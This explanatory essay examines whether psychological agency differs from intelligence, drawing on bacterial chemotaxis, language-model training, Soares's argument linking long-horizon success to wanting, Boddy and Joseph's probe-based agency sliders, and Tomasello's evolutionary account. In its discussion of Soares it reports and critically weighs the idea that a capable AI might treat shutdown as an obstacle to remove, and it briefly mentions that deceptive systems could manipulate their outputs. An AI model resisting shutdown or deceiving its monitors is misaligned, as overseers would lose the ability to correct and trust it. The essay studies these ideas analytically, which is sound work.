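# Agency versus intelligence: what psychological agency requires and whether it can be built into AI systems

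## What agency and intelligence mean, and how a language model is run

Agency is the capacity to act toward goals, rather than just drift with outside forces or produce outputs. Intelligence is the ability to solve a wide range of problems, whoever sets them. Humans have a good deal of both, so we seldom need to distinguish them in everyday speech. The need is easier to see when we compare a bacterium with a language model, the kind of program that generates the text in a chatbot.

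*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, swims toward sugars such as glucose and galactose. *Microfluidic Devices Developed for and Inspired by Thermotaxis and Chemotaxis* credits this finding to work by Adler in 1966. When the cell's flagella, the filaments that propel it, rotate counter-clockwise, it runs in one direction. When they briefly rotate the other way, it tumbles and ends up pointing in a more or less random direction. It steers only by timing its tumbles. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* explains that a signalling system in the cell compares the present concentration of sugar with the recent past. The cell tumbles less often while the concentration rises and more often while it falls, so runs toward the sugar last longer than runs away from it. Once the concentration levels off, the tumbling rate returns to its baseline. The response therefore depends on differences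 in concentration and not on the absolute amount, according to *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments*. Nobody gives the bacterium this task, and the sugar helps keep it alive.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He worked it out with the company's language model, Claude. The proof fills about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and two independent groups confirmed it within a day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). Few people have solved a harder problem, but Claude did not take it up unprompted. According to Alpöge's account, summarised in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*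 (2026), he directed the project toward a promising approach, and Claude then made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. A language model computes only when a person or a program calls it, and does nothing between requests.

### Working definitions

Other writers define agency and intelligence differently. Chai and Railton (2025), a computer scientist and a philosopher at the University of Michigan, describe intelligence in *Agency in Humans and AI* as a flexible capacity for solving problems. The definition of intelligence above is close to theirs, but adds the words "whoever sets them" so that the solver need not have chosen the problem. Requiring that choice would settle by definition how intelligence relates to agency.

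Chai and Railton describe agency through seven capacities that a system can have in varying degrees, rather than through one canonical definition. An agent can represent its surroundings, its own state and the behaviours open to it. It can have goals, assign expected values to the available behaviours, and select and start one of them. It can plan a sequence of actions and monitor its progress, and it can learn from the difference between what it expected and what happened. The seventh capacity is autonomy, which means doing all of this more or less without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch has barely any of these capacities. A sponge larva cannot plan, but it swims toward light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to anchor. A robot vacuum cleaner can learn a map of the room and switch itself on when dust builds up. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny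 that the larva and the vacuum cleaner are agents, provided that one keeps their limits in view. They do not count a grain of sand in a current as an agent, even if it follows the same path as the larva.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello defines agency more narrowly. In *Agency and Intentionality* (2025), he describes psychological agents as organisms that pursue goals, make informed decisions about how best to pursue them in the current situation, and monitor whether their behaviour is working. He argues that such organisms exist because nature cannot prepare a creature in advance for every situation it might meet. The bacterium is hard to classify under this definition. It tends to move toward sugar and tracks whether conditions are improving, but it can only run or tumble, and it is unclear whether changing how often it tumbles counts as a decision.

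### Four senses of "agent"

The word "agent" comes from the Latin *agere*, to do or to drive. As Benthall and Clark (2025) point out in *Validity Is What You Need*, anything that does anything is an agent in that basic sense. Four narrower senses are in use, and an argument that switches between them proves much less than it seems to.

In law and economics, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of somebody else, the principal, and serves the principal's purposes. Much commercial talk of "AI agents" uses the word in roughly this sense, for a program that books a flight or repairs code for a user. Industry has also stretched the word further. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) lists applications now called agents, including a set of language models linked together to make medical decisions and a model connected to web search and laboratory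 automation. Benthall and Clark define today's "agentic AI" as a way of delivering software to businesses, which may well be accurate about the market but has no bearing on psychology.

AI textbooks use "agent" in a more demanding sense, to mean a decision-maker. In the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, as Benthall and Clark summarise it, an agent differs from a mere program because it operates under autonomous control, perceives its environment, persists for a long time, adapts to change and takes on goals. A rational agent acts to achieve the best expected outcome. A self-driving taxi could meet this specification, and an engineer can build one without forming a view on whether it has any psychology.

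Before engineers adopted the word "agentic", social psychologists used it for people who initiate and direct their own behaviour, according to *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025). Tomasello's idea of a psychological agent belongs to this tradition, and he extends it to other animals. A cat stalking a bird is plausibly an agent in this sense, though it doesn't act on anyone else's behalf.

A moral agent is one that can bear responsibility for what it does. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), written for software engineers, distinguishes the technical term "agentic AI" from philosophical notions of agency, including moral agency. Philosophers have argued for more than two decades over whether software could be a moral agent. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) cites works on the question from Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders's "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004) to Carissa Véliz's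 "Moral Zombies" (2021), whose subtitle gives a negative answer. Something can have psychological agency without being a moral agent, as with a cat, which hardly anyone blames for killing a bird.

The dispute over whether engineers can build agency into AI systems is about agency in the psychological sense. Showing that a program books flights reliably does not settle it, and neither does arguing that the program deserves no blame when it books the wrong flight.

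### Action as behaviour that a belief and a desire cause

Philosophers usually explain agency in terms of action. Driving a car and sneezing are both things a body does, but only driving is an action. On the standard account, which Donald Davidson put into its modern form in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), an action is behaviour caused by a belief and a desire. For example, a woman takes an umbrella because she believes it is going to rain and wants to stay dry. If she enjoyed getting wet, she would leave the umbrella behind, even though she still believed it was going to rain.

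She may also know that the umbrella matches her coat. That gives her a second reason to take it, but it need not be the reason for which she took it. Davidson explains the difference by saying that only one of the two reasons caused her to take it. The reason must also cause the action in the right way. In a stock example, a climber intends to let go of the rope and kill the man below him, and the intention makes him so nervous that the rope slips through his hand. His intention caused the death, but he did not let go intentionally. No account of "the right way" is generally accepted, and some philosophers reject the causal approach for this reason. Elizabeth Anscombe had earlier explained intentional action through the agent's reasons and her practical knowledge of what she is doing.

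Daniel Dennett proposed a looser standard, calling a system intentional if attributing beliefs and desires to it successfully explains and predicts its behaviour. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* treats this as a bridge from human psychology to machines. For Davidson, successful prediction is not enough, because the desire must be one of the causes of what the system does.

AI researchers have written software on this pattern for decades. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes "belief-desire-intention" agents, programs from the tradition of logical reasoning that carry explicit goals and choose actions to achieve them. But a programmer who names a list "desires" does not thereby make its entries desires.

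### How a language model works

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for each token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers that start out random. The largest models have more than a trillion weights.

Training begins with prediction. Developers feed the model a huge body of text, often trillions of tokens, and at each position the model computes probabilities for the next token from the tokens before it. The token that really came next serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to label the data. In symbols, the training procedure adjusts the weights Θ to make this sum as large as possible:

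L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁ ; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token at position i, which the model predicts from the k tokens before it. The sum is higher when the model assigns a higher probability to the real text. After this stage, the model continues text fluently but is not yet much use for answering questions. Developers then train it on examples of instructions and good responses.

Next comes training by reward. Reinforcement learning is training in which a system tries actions and an algorithm changes the system so that it earns more reward over time. At each step the system, which the textbooks call an agent, takes an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The algorithm then shifts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each state, toward actions that paid off. Some of these pay off only much later, so the agent has to weigh future rewards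 as well as the immediate one. An equation due to Richard Bellman expresses this:

V(x) = maxₐ { F(x, a) + β V(T(x, a)) }

The value V of a state x is the highest total the agent can get by choosing an action a. That total is the immediate reward F for the action plus the discounted value of the state T that the action leads to. A discount factor β reduces the value of T because it lies in the future.

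For a language model, the action is writing text. The model produces answers, something scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The score can come from a second model that approximates human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the solution is correct or the code compiles. Benthall and Clark observe that chatbots whose training maximises users' approval are already agents by the textbook definition. They also observe that there are many trivial ways to satisfy a Bellman equation, which is a good reason not to infer much about psychology from the word "reward". Reinforcement learning produces weights that tend to generate rewarded text, and it takes a further argument to show that it also produces a desire for anything.

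The weights stay fixed in ordinary use. A user sends a prompt, and the model computes probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. Van Duijn and colleagues describe language models as "memory-less functions", meaning that the model retains nothing from one call to the next. A chatbot appears to remember a conversation because the program around it includes the earlier exchanges in each new prompt. Between calls the model does no computation, so it cannot be waiting or making plans. A bare model is one used in this way, producing text in response to a prompt and otherwise inactive.

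A surrounding program, or harness, can call the model repeatedly, adding new observations and stored notes to the prompt and carrying out the model's tool requests. The model and harness together are a looped model.

### What a looped model might still lack

People still set most of the goals that looped models pursue. In Chai and Railton's examples, a passenger names an autonomous car's destination or an engineer assigns a coding task, and the system chooses sub-goals and plans. Humans and other animals also form and revise their end goals. One suggestion is that an agent must have desires, states that set what it is trying to bring about, as the belief-desire picture of action requires. Another is that it must have needs, conditions that must hold for it to keep existing or functioning. A third is that it must sometimes explore without direction, serving no assigned task or previously chosen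 goal, as a toddler does when emptying a cupboard.

The proposal to test against these requirements is that a language model running in a continuous sense-act loop is already a minimal agent, the simplest kind of system that counts as an agent. In this loop, the model repeatedly observes, acts and observes what its action changed. *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (Tomasello, 2025) recommends that AI researchers study how biological agents evolved, and finds a series of qualitatively distinct architectures on the line that led to humans. Defenders of the proposal therefore have to show that a loop around a text predictor has the organisation that makes an animal an agent, rather than merely running a bare model repeatedly.

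## Whether intelligence and agency can exist apart

The proposal that a sense-act loop turns a language model into an agent assumes that the model was already intelligent. If intelligence cannot exist without agency, the model without the loop was either already an agent or not intelligent.

### Two opposite slogans

In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2023) argued that with systems such as ChatGPT people have "liberated agency from intelligence". In his view, these models process the form of a text statistically to achieve what people achieve by understanding its meaning. Part of his evidence was that the models made simple mistakes. For example, the ChatGPT of early 2023 gave a wrong answer when asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. Such mistakes are weak evidence about models that now prove open conjectures, but his main point doesn't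 depend on them, because a system could in principle answer every question correctly without understanding any of them.

The journalist Benj Edwards, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025), called language models "intelligence without agency", a voice that comes from no one.

Floridi and Edwards disagree much less than their slogans suggest. For Floridi, intelligence requires understanding, while agency requires only successful action that can improve through learning. He contrasts the models with a sea wave, which changes things but cannot learn to change them differently. For Edwards, agency requires someone behind the words, but a system can be intelligent without anyone there. Both think the models perform well without anyone inside them meaning anything by it, but Floridi calls this performance agency and Edwards calls it intelligence. In a later lecture, announced in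 Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Floridi even lists problem-solving among the things these agents do without understanding or intention. If intelligence is the ability to solve a wide range of problems, Floridi's "agency" already includes a good deal of it. Striano similarly says in *Can artificial agents act?* that whether intelligence requires understanding as well as problem-solving probably depends on the definition.

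Floridi's idea of an agent is also very broad. In 2004 he and J.W. Sanders described an agent as a system that initiates a transformation, produces an effect or exerts power on its environment, and they accepted that this description does not distinguish a person from an earthquake. They also gave the stricter criteria of interactivity, autonomy and adaptivity, but these may still be too broad. According to *From AI to Octopi and Back*, an octopus's tentacles meet all three without being agents. Wong (2025) criticizes Floridi and much of the literature for assuming that artificial systems can act and never examining how.

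The philosopher Maud van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), raises two objections to the slogan. The first is that a language model does not produce meaningful text alone. Somebody has to write a suitable prompt, check the result and ask for corrections, which requires understanding what would make the text good. The second is that if the agent that writes the text consists of a model and its user together, then the agent is intelligent, because one of its parts is. Van Lier borrows this idea of a collaborative agent from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who applied it to automated cars and weapons that work under human supervision.

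Van Lier would prefer to reserve "agent" for something that things can be "up to". That standard is hard to apply to machines, as van Lier's example of a self-driving laboratory shows, where an AI system generates hypotheses and designs experiments, and a robotic platform carries them out. The laboratory takes over work that only a researcher could do before, which looks like autonomy. But it does so within a narrow field and often by a predetermined method, which looks more like automation at a higher level. Van Lier leaves open which description is right.

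### A definition with an agent built in

The best-known formal definition of intelligence seems to rule out intelligence without agency from the start. After collecting some 70 definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed them in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

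Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence score, and π is the agent. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, and μ is one of them. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, capped to keep the sum finite. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program gets a weight of about one in a million. Simple environments count for much more, but an agent needs to do well in a great many environments to score highly.

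AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier, has the highest possible score, and the scale extends down to the simplest reactive agents. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) points out that nobody can use the formula directly to grade a real system.

Legg and Hutter include goals because, they argue in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, an agent's intelligence would have no observable consequences without an objective. An examiner cannot explain a task to a rat, or to a machine that may not understand language, so they use reward in place of a stated goal, much as an animal trainer uses food.

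But the formula's definition of an agent is minimal. Mathematically, π is a rule that assigns an action to each history of observations and rewards, and it can be a lookup table. The goal is whatever the environment rewards, so the agent doesn't have to form the goal, care about it or even represent it. A bare language model fits the formula if the prompt is the observation, the reply is the action and a grader gives the reward. On this definition, intelligence without an agent is impossible, but only for the trivial reason that a score has to belong to something. It doesn't follow that an intelligent system has psychological agency.

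Other definitions in Legg and Hutter's collection have different implications. The psychologist David Wechsler, who designed widely used intelligence tests, counted the ability to "act purposefully" as part of intelligence. If he was right, intelligence requires a fairly rich kind of agency. Lewis Terman, another pioneer of testing, defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, which something without purposes might conceivably do. Defining intelligence as skill at solving problems, whoever sets them, does not settle whether intelligence requires agency, so answering that question requires looking at cases.

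### A bacterium, a calculator, a chess engine and a mathematician

If steering toward a goal by feedback is enough for agency, agents without much intelligence are easy to find. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* is one, since it keeps correcting its course toward sugar, yet it can solve very few problems besides finding food in a liquid. Someone who thinks agency requires real decisions will hesitate to call it an agent, but not because of its low intelligence.

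Intelligence without agency is harder to establish. A pocket calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers faster than any person and has no goals, which shows that a machine can excel in a narrow field without having goals. But a calculator can only do arithmetic, so it is not intelligent in the sense of being able to solve a wide range of problems.

*Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, an essay that calls itself highly speculative, argues that a system can perform well without being an agent only if it handles a narrow range of situations. A calculator's makers can work out the right procedure for every input in advance. Nobody can do that for a system that has to enter unfamiliar environments, learn their rules and perform well. Such a system must build new procedures as it goes, and it needs some internal measure of success to tell better procedures from worse ones. The essay concludes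 that the system is maximising that measure, and so is an agent with a goal.

The argument is plausible up to its last step. A general problem-solver needs a way to measure its progress. But that measure could come with each new problem and disappear when the problem is solved, as when a person works through a book of puzzles that someone else chose. Such a system would take on a new goal with each problem and have no lasting goal of its own.

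A chess engine falls between the calculator and the general problem-solver. It plays much better than any human and wins however its opponent moves, so from outside it looks as though it is trying to bring about checkmate. But its skill and its apparent goal are both limited to chess. If the best move would cause someone to unplug the computer, the engine would play it anyway, because its calculations don't include being unplugged.

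None of these machines has broad intelligence. The best test case for that is a set of 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, which OpenAI published in October 2026. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. Most came from one fixed procedure and took about three hours of computation each on average. The exceptions include the work on the Riemann zeta function, whose write-up a human edited for readability. The solved problems range from algebra and geometry to probability and logic, and many had defeated experts for decades, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). OpenAI told Scientific American, and Engadget's *OpenAI just posted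 hundreds more results on major math problems* reported, that nearly every paper was a single AI agent's response to a single prompt.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, quotes an instruction from the model's prompt: even if a problem was "open", "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution." The model got its goal from this instruction and its problems from mathematicians, who had posed them long before.

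This weakens van Lier's first objection considerably. In 2023 a user had to coax and correct a chatbot to get a decent essay. In most of these cases, people supplied only a problem and a standard instruction before the paper appeared, and nobody had to know what a good proof would look like. Where the paper came with code that a computer can check, nobody even had to judge whether the proof was right. Van Lier's point about collaborative agents holds up better, because OpenAI's staff still decided what the model would work on, although their role was closer to commissioning the work than to editing it.

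The model had intelligence without agency if agency requires choosing one's own ends, since it chose none of these problems. This is much less clear if agency requires only the deciding and monitoring in Tomasello's definition, because three hours of work on an open problem almost certainly includes trying an approach, noticing that it fails and switching to another. News reports called these systems "AI agents", and the name may fit a model working on a proof better than it fits a program that books flights. The example shows that intelligence can exist without self-chosen goals, but not that it can exist without the pursuit of goals.

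Chai and Railton hold that agency is central to how intelligence develops, in animals and in machines. They could be right even if a model no longer needs agency once it is intelligent. For example, a model can learn by trial and error during training and afterwards only answer questions.

### Whether success at long tasks requires wanting

Nate Soares, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, thinks that intelligence and goal pursuit go together once tasks get long. In his essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he says a system "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside it. An ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples in this sense, but people might reasonably say it did if it spat out the oranges inside it, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples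 and plugged itself in.

The argument then goes as follows:

1. A long task, such as a new large-scale engineering project, means getting a complicated world into one particular state that it would be very unlikely to reach by itself.
2. The world is too large and too poorly observed for any plan to foresee everything, so obstacles will come up along the way.
3. A system that took up a new target whenever it met an obstacle would not reliably reach the one it started with. To succeed, it has to keep finding new routes to the same target.
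4. Finding new routes to the same target, whatever gets in the way, is wanting in the behavioural sense.

Soares concludes that a system good at long tasks wants things, and wants them more consistently as it gets better. He admits that this is close to a tautology. It still matters, because many people in 2023 took comfort in how language models did not seem to want anything. On his account, this apparent lack of wants was the same fact as the models' being bad at long tasks, and it would go away as they improved.

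Some experimental evidence bears on this claim. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes simple tests for traits, such as persistence and adaptability, that its researchers suspected underlie success at long tasks. Scores on one adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, correlated at r = 0.95 with scores on SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software repairs. Scores on three other tests correlated with SWE-Bench scores at above 0.8. Soares would expect these correlations, but they would also appear if newer models were simply better at nearly everything, so they can't show that persistence is what makes models succeed at long tasks.

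Premises 1 and 2 fit some hard problems better than others. Running a company means reacting to competitors, strikes and late deliveries, but a solver can work out a proof or a design on paper while the problem stays the same. OpenAI's mathematics model presumably met plenty of dead ends, but it didn't have to react to outside events. Its success is therefore weaker evidence about Soares's claim than the difficulty of the mathematics might suggest.

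A more direct reply is to accept the premises but attribute the wanting to the larger system rather than to the model inside it. Suppose that a program prompts a language model with "Given the obstacles so far, what should we do next to get X?", carries out the suggestion, and repeats the question with any new obstacles added. The system as a whole keeps pursuing X, but the model only answers each question, and would answer just as well if somebody replaced X with Y. Critics of Soares expected much of the agency in AI systems to come from programs like this, and they compared the model to a short-sighted employee whose manager cares about the long run. Similarly, an autopilot with a calculator inside it holds a course, while the calculator only does arithmetic.

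Soares's defenders answered that a system that wants whatever its prompt tells it to want still wants something. That seems right by his definition, which applies to whatever actually overcomes the obstacles. But the answer is a large concession, because if the goal is written in plain words in the prompt, someone can read and change it, and a highly intelligent component can exist without goals. Whether the combined system counts as an agent depends partly on what makes a goal the system's own.

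Other critics doubted that the wanting would extend beyond the task. Like the chess engine, a model could be relentless within an assignment and indifferent to everything outside it, including whether it ever gets another. Soares thinks this indifference will not last, since a system that is good at removing obstacles may come to treat an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle. His four premises don't establish that, because they show only that a successful system keeps to some target for as long as the task takes, not how broad that target is. A later reviewer of the essay added that an AI could want to finish a long task and also want to act with integrity, as people often do, and that it could choose integrity when the two conflict.

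### Agency absorbed from text

Both of these replies treat the language model itself as passive. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, disagrees and thinks that bare models already show an enormous amount of agency. He argues that models learn to imitate agents because they learn to predict text written by people, who plan, argue, bargain and try again. Researchers call this technique behavioural cloning when they use it to train robots from recordings of human operators. As evidence, Branwen points out that models write plans nobody asked for and can usefully control a robot without extra training. He also notes how quickly people connected early models to a command line and tried to make them run on their own.

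The obvious objection is that a model responds to its prompt and then stops, with no sign of wanting the world to be one way rather than another. A subtler objection is that training a model to predict text rewards it for sounding like an agent. A model can write convincingly about a character scheming to escape from prison even if no part of the model is trying to make anything happen outside the story.

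Gwern's argument explains well where a model's skills come from. Someone who can imitate a good negotiator through a long and unpredictable negotiation is, for practical purposes, a good negotiator. The argument is weaker as evidence that the model has goals. The training text contains the aims of monks, salesmen, generals and their enemies, and a model that can continue any of their letters has learned how to pursue all of those aims without having any of them as its own goal. A prompt or further training determines which aims it pursues. A bare model would then have the skills of many different agents, which would make it more of an agent than a calculator but less of one than a cat.

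### The orthogonality thesis is a different claim

Whether intelligence and agency can exist apart is a different question from the orthogonality thesis, an idea in the literature on AI risk that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named. The thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. On this view, a superhuman intellect could aim to cure diseases or to count blades of grass, and its intelligence alone would not lead it to choose the worthier goal.

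The orthogonality thesis is about which goals an intelligent system can have, and it leaves open whether such a system could have none. If a programmer reversed a chess engine's scoring of positions, the engine would search just as skilfully for ways to lose. Its skill is compatible with opposite goals, as Bostrom would predict, but an engine with no scoring at all would have no basis for choosing a move. One could therefore accept the thesis and still hold, as Soares does, that high ability at long tasks always comes with some goal.

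Soares also makes a claim close to orthogonality, arguing that a system may end up pursuing a different target from the one its developers trained it on. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans ended up wanting good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. Those wants led to plenty of descendants in the ancestral environment, but the invention of birth control made it obvious that humans had never been aiming for descendants.

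### Measuring agency separately

If intelligence and agency are different properties, it should be possible to measure one without measuring the other. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, complain that existing tests of AI agents run them together, because the tests mostly record how many tasks a system completes. They propose three dimensions of agency, which they chose because these appear most often across biology, philosophy, psychology, law and computer science:

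- *Preference rigidity* is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding from task to task, whatever the task at hand calls for.
- *Independent operation* is how far it goes ahead on reasonable assumptions of its own, without repeatedly asking a human for clarification.
- *Goal persistence* is how doggedly it pursues a goal when its first approaches fail, changing its strategy but not its aim.

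Boddy and Joseph want to read these off the model's internal activity and not its output, which a deceptive system could manipulate. Their method builds on earlier work in which researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that look for a pattern in the numbers inside a model. Those probes picked out what the model had inferred about its user's age, gender, education and social class, and also let the user alter it. Boddy and Joseph would train similar probes on scenarios that call for more or less of each dimension, and then adjust the model while it runs:

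h ← h + α · v

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the model's state at a given layer, v is the direction in which that list shifts when a trait such as persistence increases, and α sets the size of the shift. A second probe measures the result, and a controller adjusts α until the reading matches a target between −1 and 1. This would create a set of "agency sliders". An operator of critical infrastructure might choose high persistence and low independence, while a research assistant might get more independence and less rigidity. Regulators could require tests at standard settings or cap the settings.

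Boddy and Joseph say their proposal still needs testing on real systems. They treat agency as independent of intelligence, but two of their definitions seem to depend on intelligence. Making *reasonable* assumptions takes judgement, and so does finding a new strategy when the old one fails. A system that isn't intelligent enough to find a new strategy, and keeps repeating the old one, isn't very persistent by their definition. The dimensions also leave out where the goal came from, so a model that worked stubbornly on an assigned proof could score as high as one that had chosen the problem itself.

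If the sliders work, they would still be a good way to test Soares's argument. Researchers could turn goal persistence down and measure how a model's scores changed on short and long tasks. Soares should expect scores on the long tasks to fall sharply. If the model still completed them as well as before, either the probe had failed to capture goal persistence or success at long tasks requires less wanting than he thinks.

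## Agency as the control of behaviour by feedback

Soares's idea of wanting and Boddy and Joseph's idea of goal persistence both describe a system that keeps pursuing the same outcome despite obstacles. The simplest mechanism that does this is feedback control, in which the system compares the state it observes with a target state and acts to reduce the difference. Tomasello builds his account of psychological agency on this mechanism.

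A household thermostat shows how feedback control works. Suppose the owner sets the target at 20 degrees Celsius and the thermometer reads 17. The thermostat subtracts the reading from the target, gets 3 degrees and switches the heater on. If the heater warms the room by half a degree every five minutes, the reading reaches 20 after half an hour and the heater goes off. (Real thermostats let the temperature drift a little past the target before they switch, so that the heater doesn't constantly turn on and off.) Then someone opens a window, the reading drops to 18, and the heater comes back on, although the thermostat receives no information about the window. A heater on a half-hour timer would have warmed the room equally well at first, but it would have stayed off while the open window let the room get cold.

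In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Tomasello used traffic lights to draw the same contrast. He said that he and his 11-year-old daughter had agreed that a light that changes on a timer is a dumb machine, and that he had asked her how she would make it more intelligent. She suggested a camera and a rule that gives the green light to the longest queue.

Tomasello thinks that animals that act flexibly are organised in the same way. Spinuzzi (2023), summarising Tomasello's book *The Evolution of Agency*, lists three central parts: a goal, a means of perception, and a device that compares what is perceived with the goal to make and carry out a decision. A lizard hunting a cricket has the goal of eating it. The lizard perceives where the cricket is, compares that with where it needs to be, decides whether to charge, and acts on the decision. It also monitors the result, so if the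 cricket jumps away, the lizard perceives a new mismatch and the cycle starts again.

Causation therefore runs in a circle, from perception to action and back to perception. Behaviourist psychology described a straight line from stimulus to response, and Tomasello accepts that description for reflexes, such as blinking when something flies toward the eye. But he thinks it leaves out why the stimulus matters in most other behaviour. The lizard turns when the cricket jumps because it is trying to catch the cricket, and a lizard that had just eaten might ignore the jump.

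Critics worry that talk of an animal "deciding" implies a little person inside its head, whose own decisions would then need explaining. Tomasello compares this to a dispute in biology, in which vitalists held that living things contain a special substance. Living things turned out to be ordinary matter organised in an unusual way, and he thinks the same is true of agents. The thermostat supports his view, since it compares the temperature with a target without anyone inside it.

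### Why evolution would favour agents

Tomasello (2024), in *Die Evolution des Handelns*, the German edition of his book, begins by observing that complex behaviour need not involve much agency, which depends on how far the individual controls what it does. Spiders weave webs and ants build anthills, and these behaviours are at least as complex as anything a monkey does. But the spider's inherited biology largely controls the weaving, and the individual spider has little control over it.

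His main example is a squirrel with a nut. Squirrels everywhere hide nuts for the winter, so the tendency is clearly inherited. But no inherited instruction could specify where this squirrel should put this nut, because the right place depends on the ground, the trees and the other squirrels nearby. Likewise, an animal's genes cannot encode the location of the nearest watering hole, since watering holes move. Natural selection can favour animals that inherit the goal and the ability to assess a situation and choose how to reach that goal.

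This makes it irrelevant whether a behaviour is innate or learned. An animal may inherit a taste for sugar, but Tomasello asks whether the taste forces it to eat every sweet thing it meets or is one consideration among several when it chooses what to eat. The explanation also implies that agency is not always worth having, because where the surroundings hardly change, a fixed response should work faster and require less brainpower.

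Once animals make choices, those choices can affect which bodies evolve. In an example that Tomasello gave Carroll, the insects on the ground disappear, and only the lizards that climb trees to catch other insects survive. Longer claws are now an advantage, which they wouldn't have been if no lizards had climbed trees.

### From worms to people

Tomasello identifies a few kinds of behavioural organisation in the line of descent that led to humans, using living animals as stand-ins for extinct ancestors. He places creatures that are animate but not agents below all of these. According to emptywheel's *Free Will, Agency, And Evolution*, a blog post on his book, his example is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a tiny worm that moves along and eats whatever food happens to enter its mouth.

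This is the least secure part of the scheme. In *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency*, published in The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador counts the same worm's navigation along chemical gradients as purposeful behaviour. Tomasello told Carroll that he avoids saying exactly when goals first appeared. He suspects that organisms without a nervous system, such as bacteria, have no goals, but calls this speculation. He says he doesn't know about insects or octopuses.

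Tomasello is confident about vertebrates, and uses lizards to represent the first *goal-directed agents*. Evolution has fixed their goals, such as eating and avoiding predators, but they pursue these goals flexibly. Tomasello says that experiments with lizards show this flexibility. emptywheel's *Goal-Directed Agency and Intentional Agency* describes a video in which a frilled lizard is chewing an insect when it notices a python. It stops, spreads its frill and runs up a tree. Tomasello thinks a lizard makes a chain of go or no-go decisions, considering one course of action at a time.

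Tomasello uses squirrels to represent early mammals, which he calls *intentional agents*. A squirrel on a branch sees a nut on a lower branch. It can jump, or go back to the trunk and run down. It looks at the nut, then at the trunk, then at the nut again before it moves. Tomasello infers that it has imagined both routes and compared them. He attributes this to an executive tier, a second level of control that supervises perception and action, plans ahead and can suppress an impulse. Rats at a fork in a maze look back and forth in much the same way, which the psychologist Edward Tolman called "vicarious trial and error".

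Glances are open to other interpretations, so experimenters have looked for ways to make an animal's uncertainty affect its choices. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (Tomasello, 2022) describes the classic design, in which an animal can attempt a problem for a large reward or decline it and still get a small one. Monkeys and a few other species attempt the easy problems and decline the hard ones, as they should if they can tell when they are likely to fail. But they typically need many hundreds of trials before they do this, and by then they may have learned which problems rarely lead to a reward.

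Great apes do better with less training, and Tomasello calls them *rational agents*. In one experiment, orangutans could choose one of three cups. Two of the cups were blue, and one of these concealed a large reward. The third was yellow and held a smaller reward that the orangutans could see. Orangutans that had seen where the large reward was hidden took the correct blue cup, while those that hadn't often took the yellow one.

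Another series of studies tested whether apes can work out *why* they are uncertain. Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter hid food in one of two opaque tubes. Chimpanzees and orangutans that had seen the hiding chose a tube almost at once, while the others first bent down and looked inside. Call then varied the set-up to test whether the apes were following a simple rule of grabbing food if they saw it and searching if they didn't. When an experimenter shook the tube so that the apes heard the food inside, they did not look. If they looked into one tube and found it empty, they chose the other without checking it. They also looked more often when the reward was more valuable. The simple rule predicts none of these results. In similar tests, several non-primate mammals did not seek out the missing information.

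In another experiment, apes saw which location had the best food and chose it, but did not receive the food. They then got new information suggesting that the best food might be somewhere else. Many checked the first location again before making a final choice. Tomasello concludes that apes have a second executive tier, which monitors the decision-making of the first. Peter Carruthers and David Williams, more cautiously, think that the apes monitor feelings of uncertainty and effort rather than their own thoughts. On either interpretation, the apes respond to uncertainty in a way that fits its cause.

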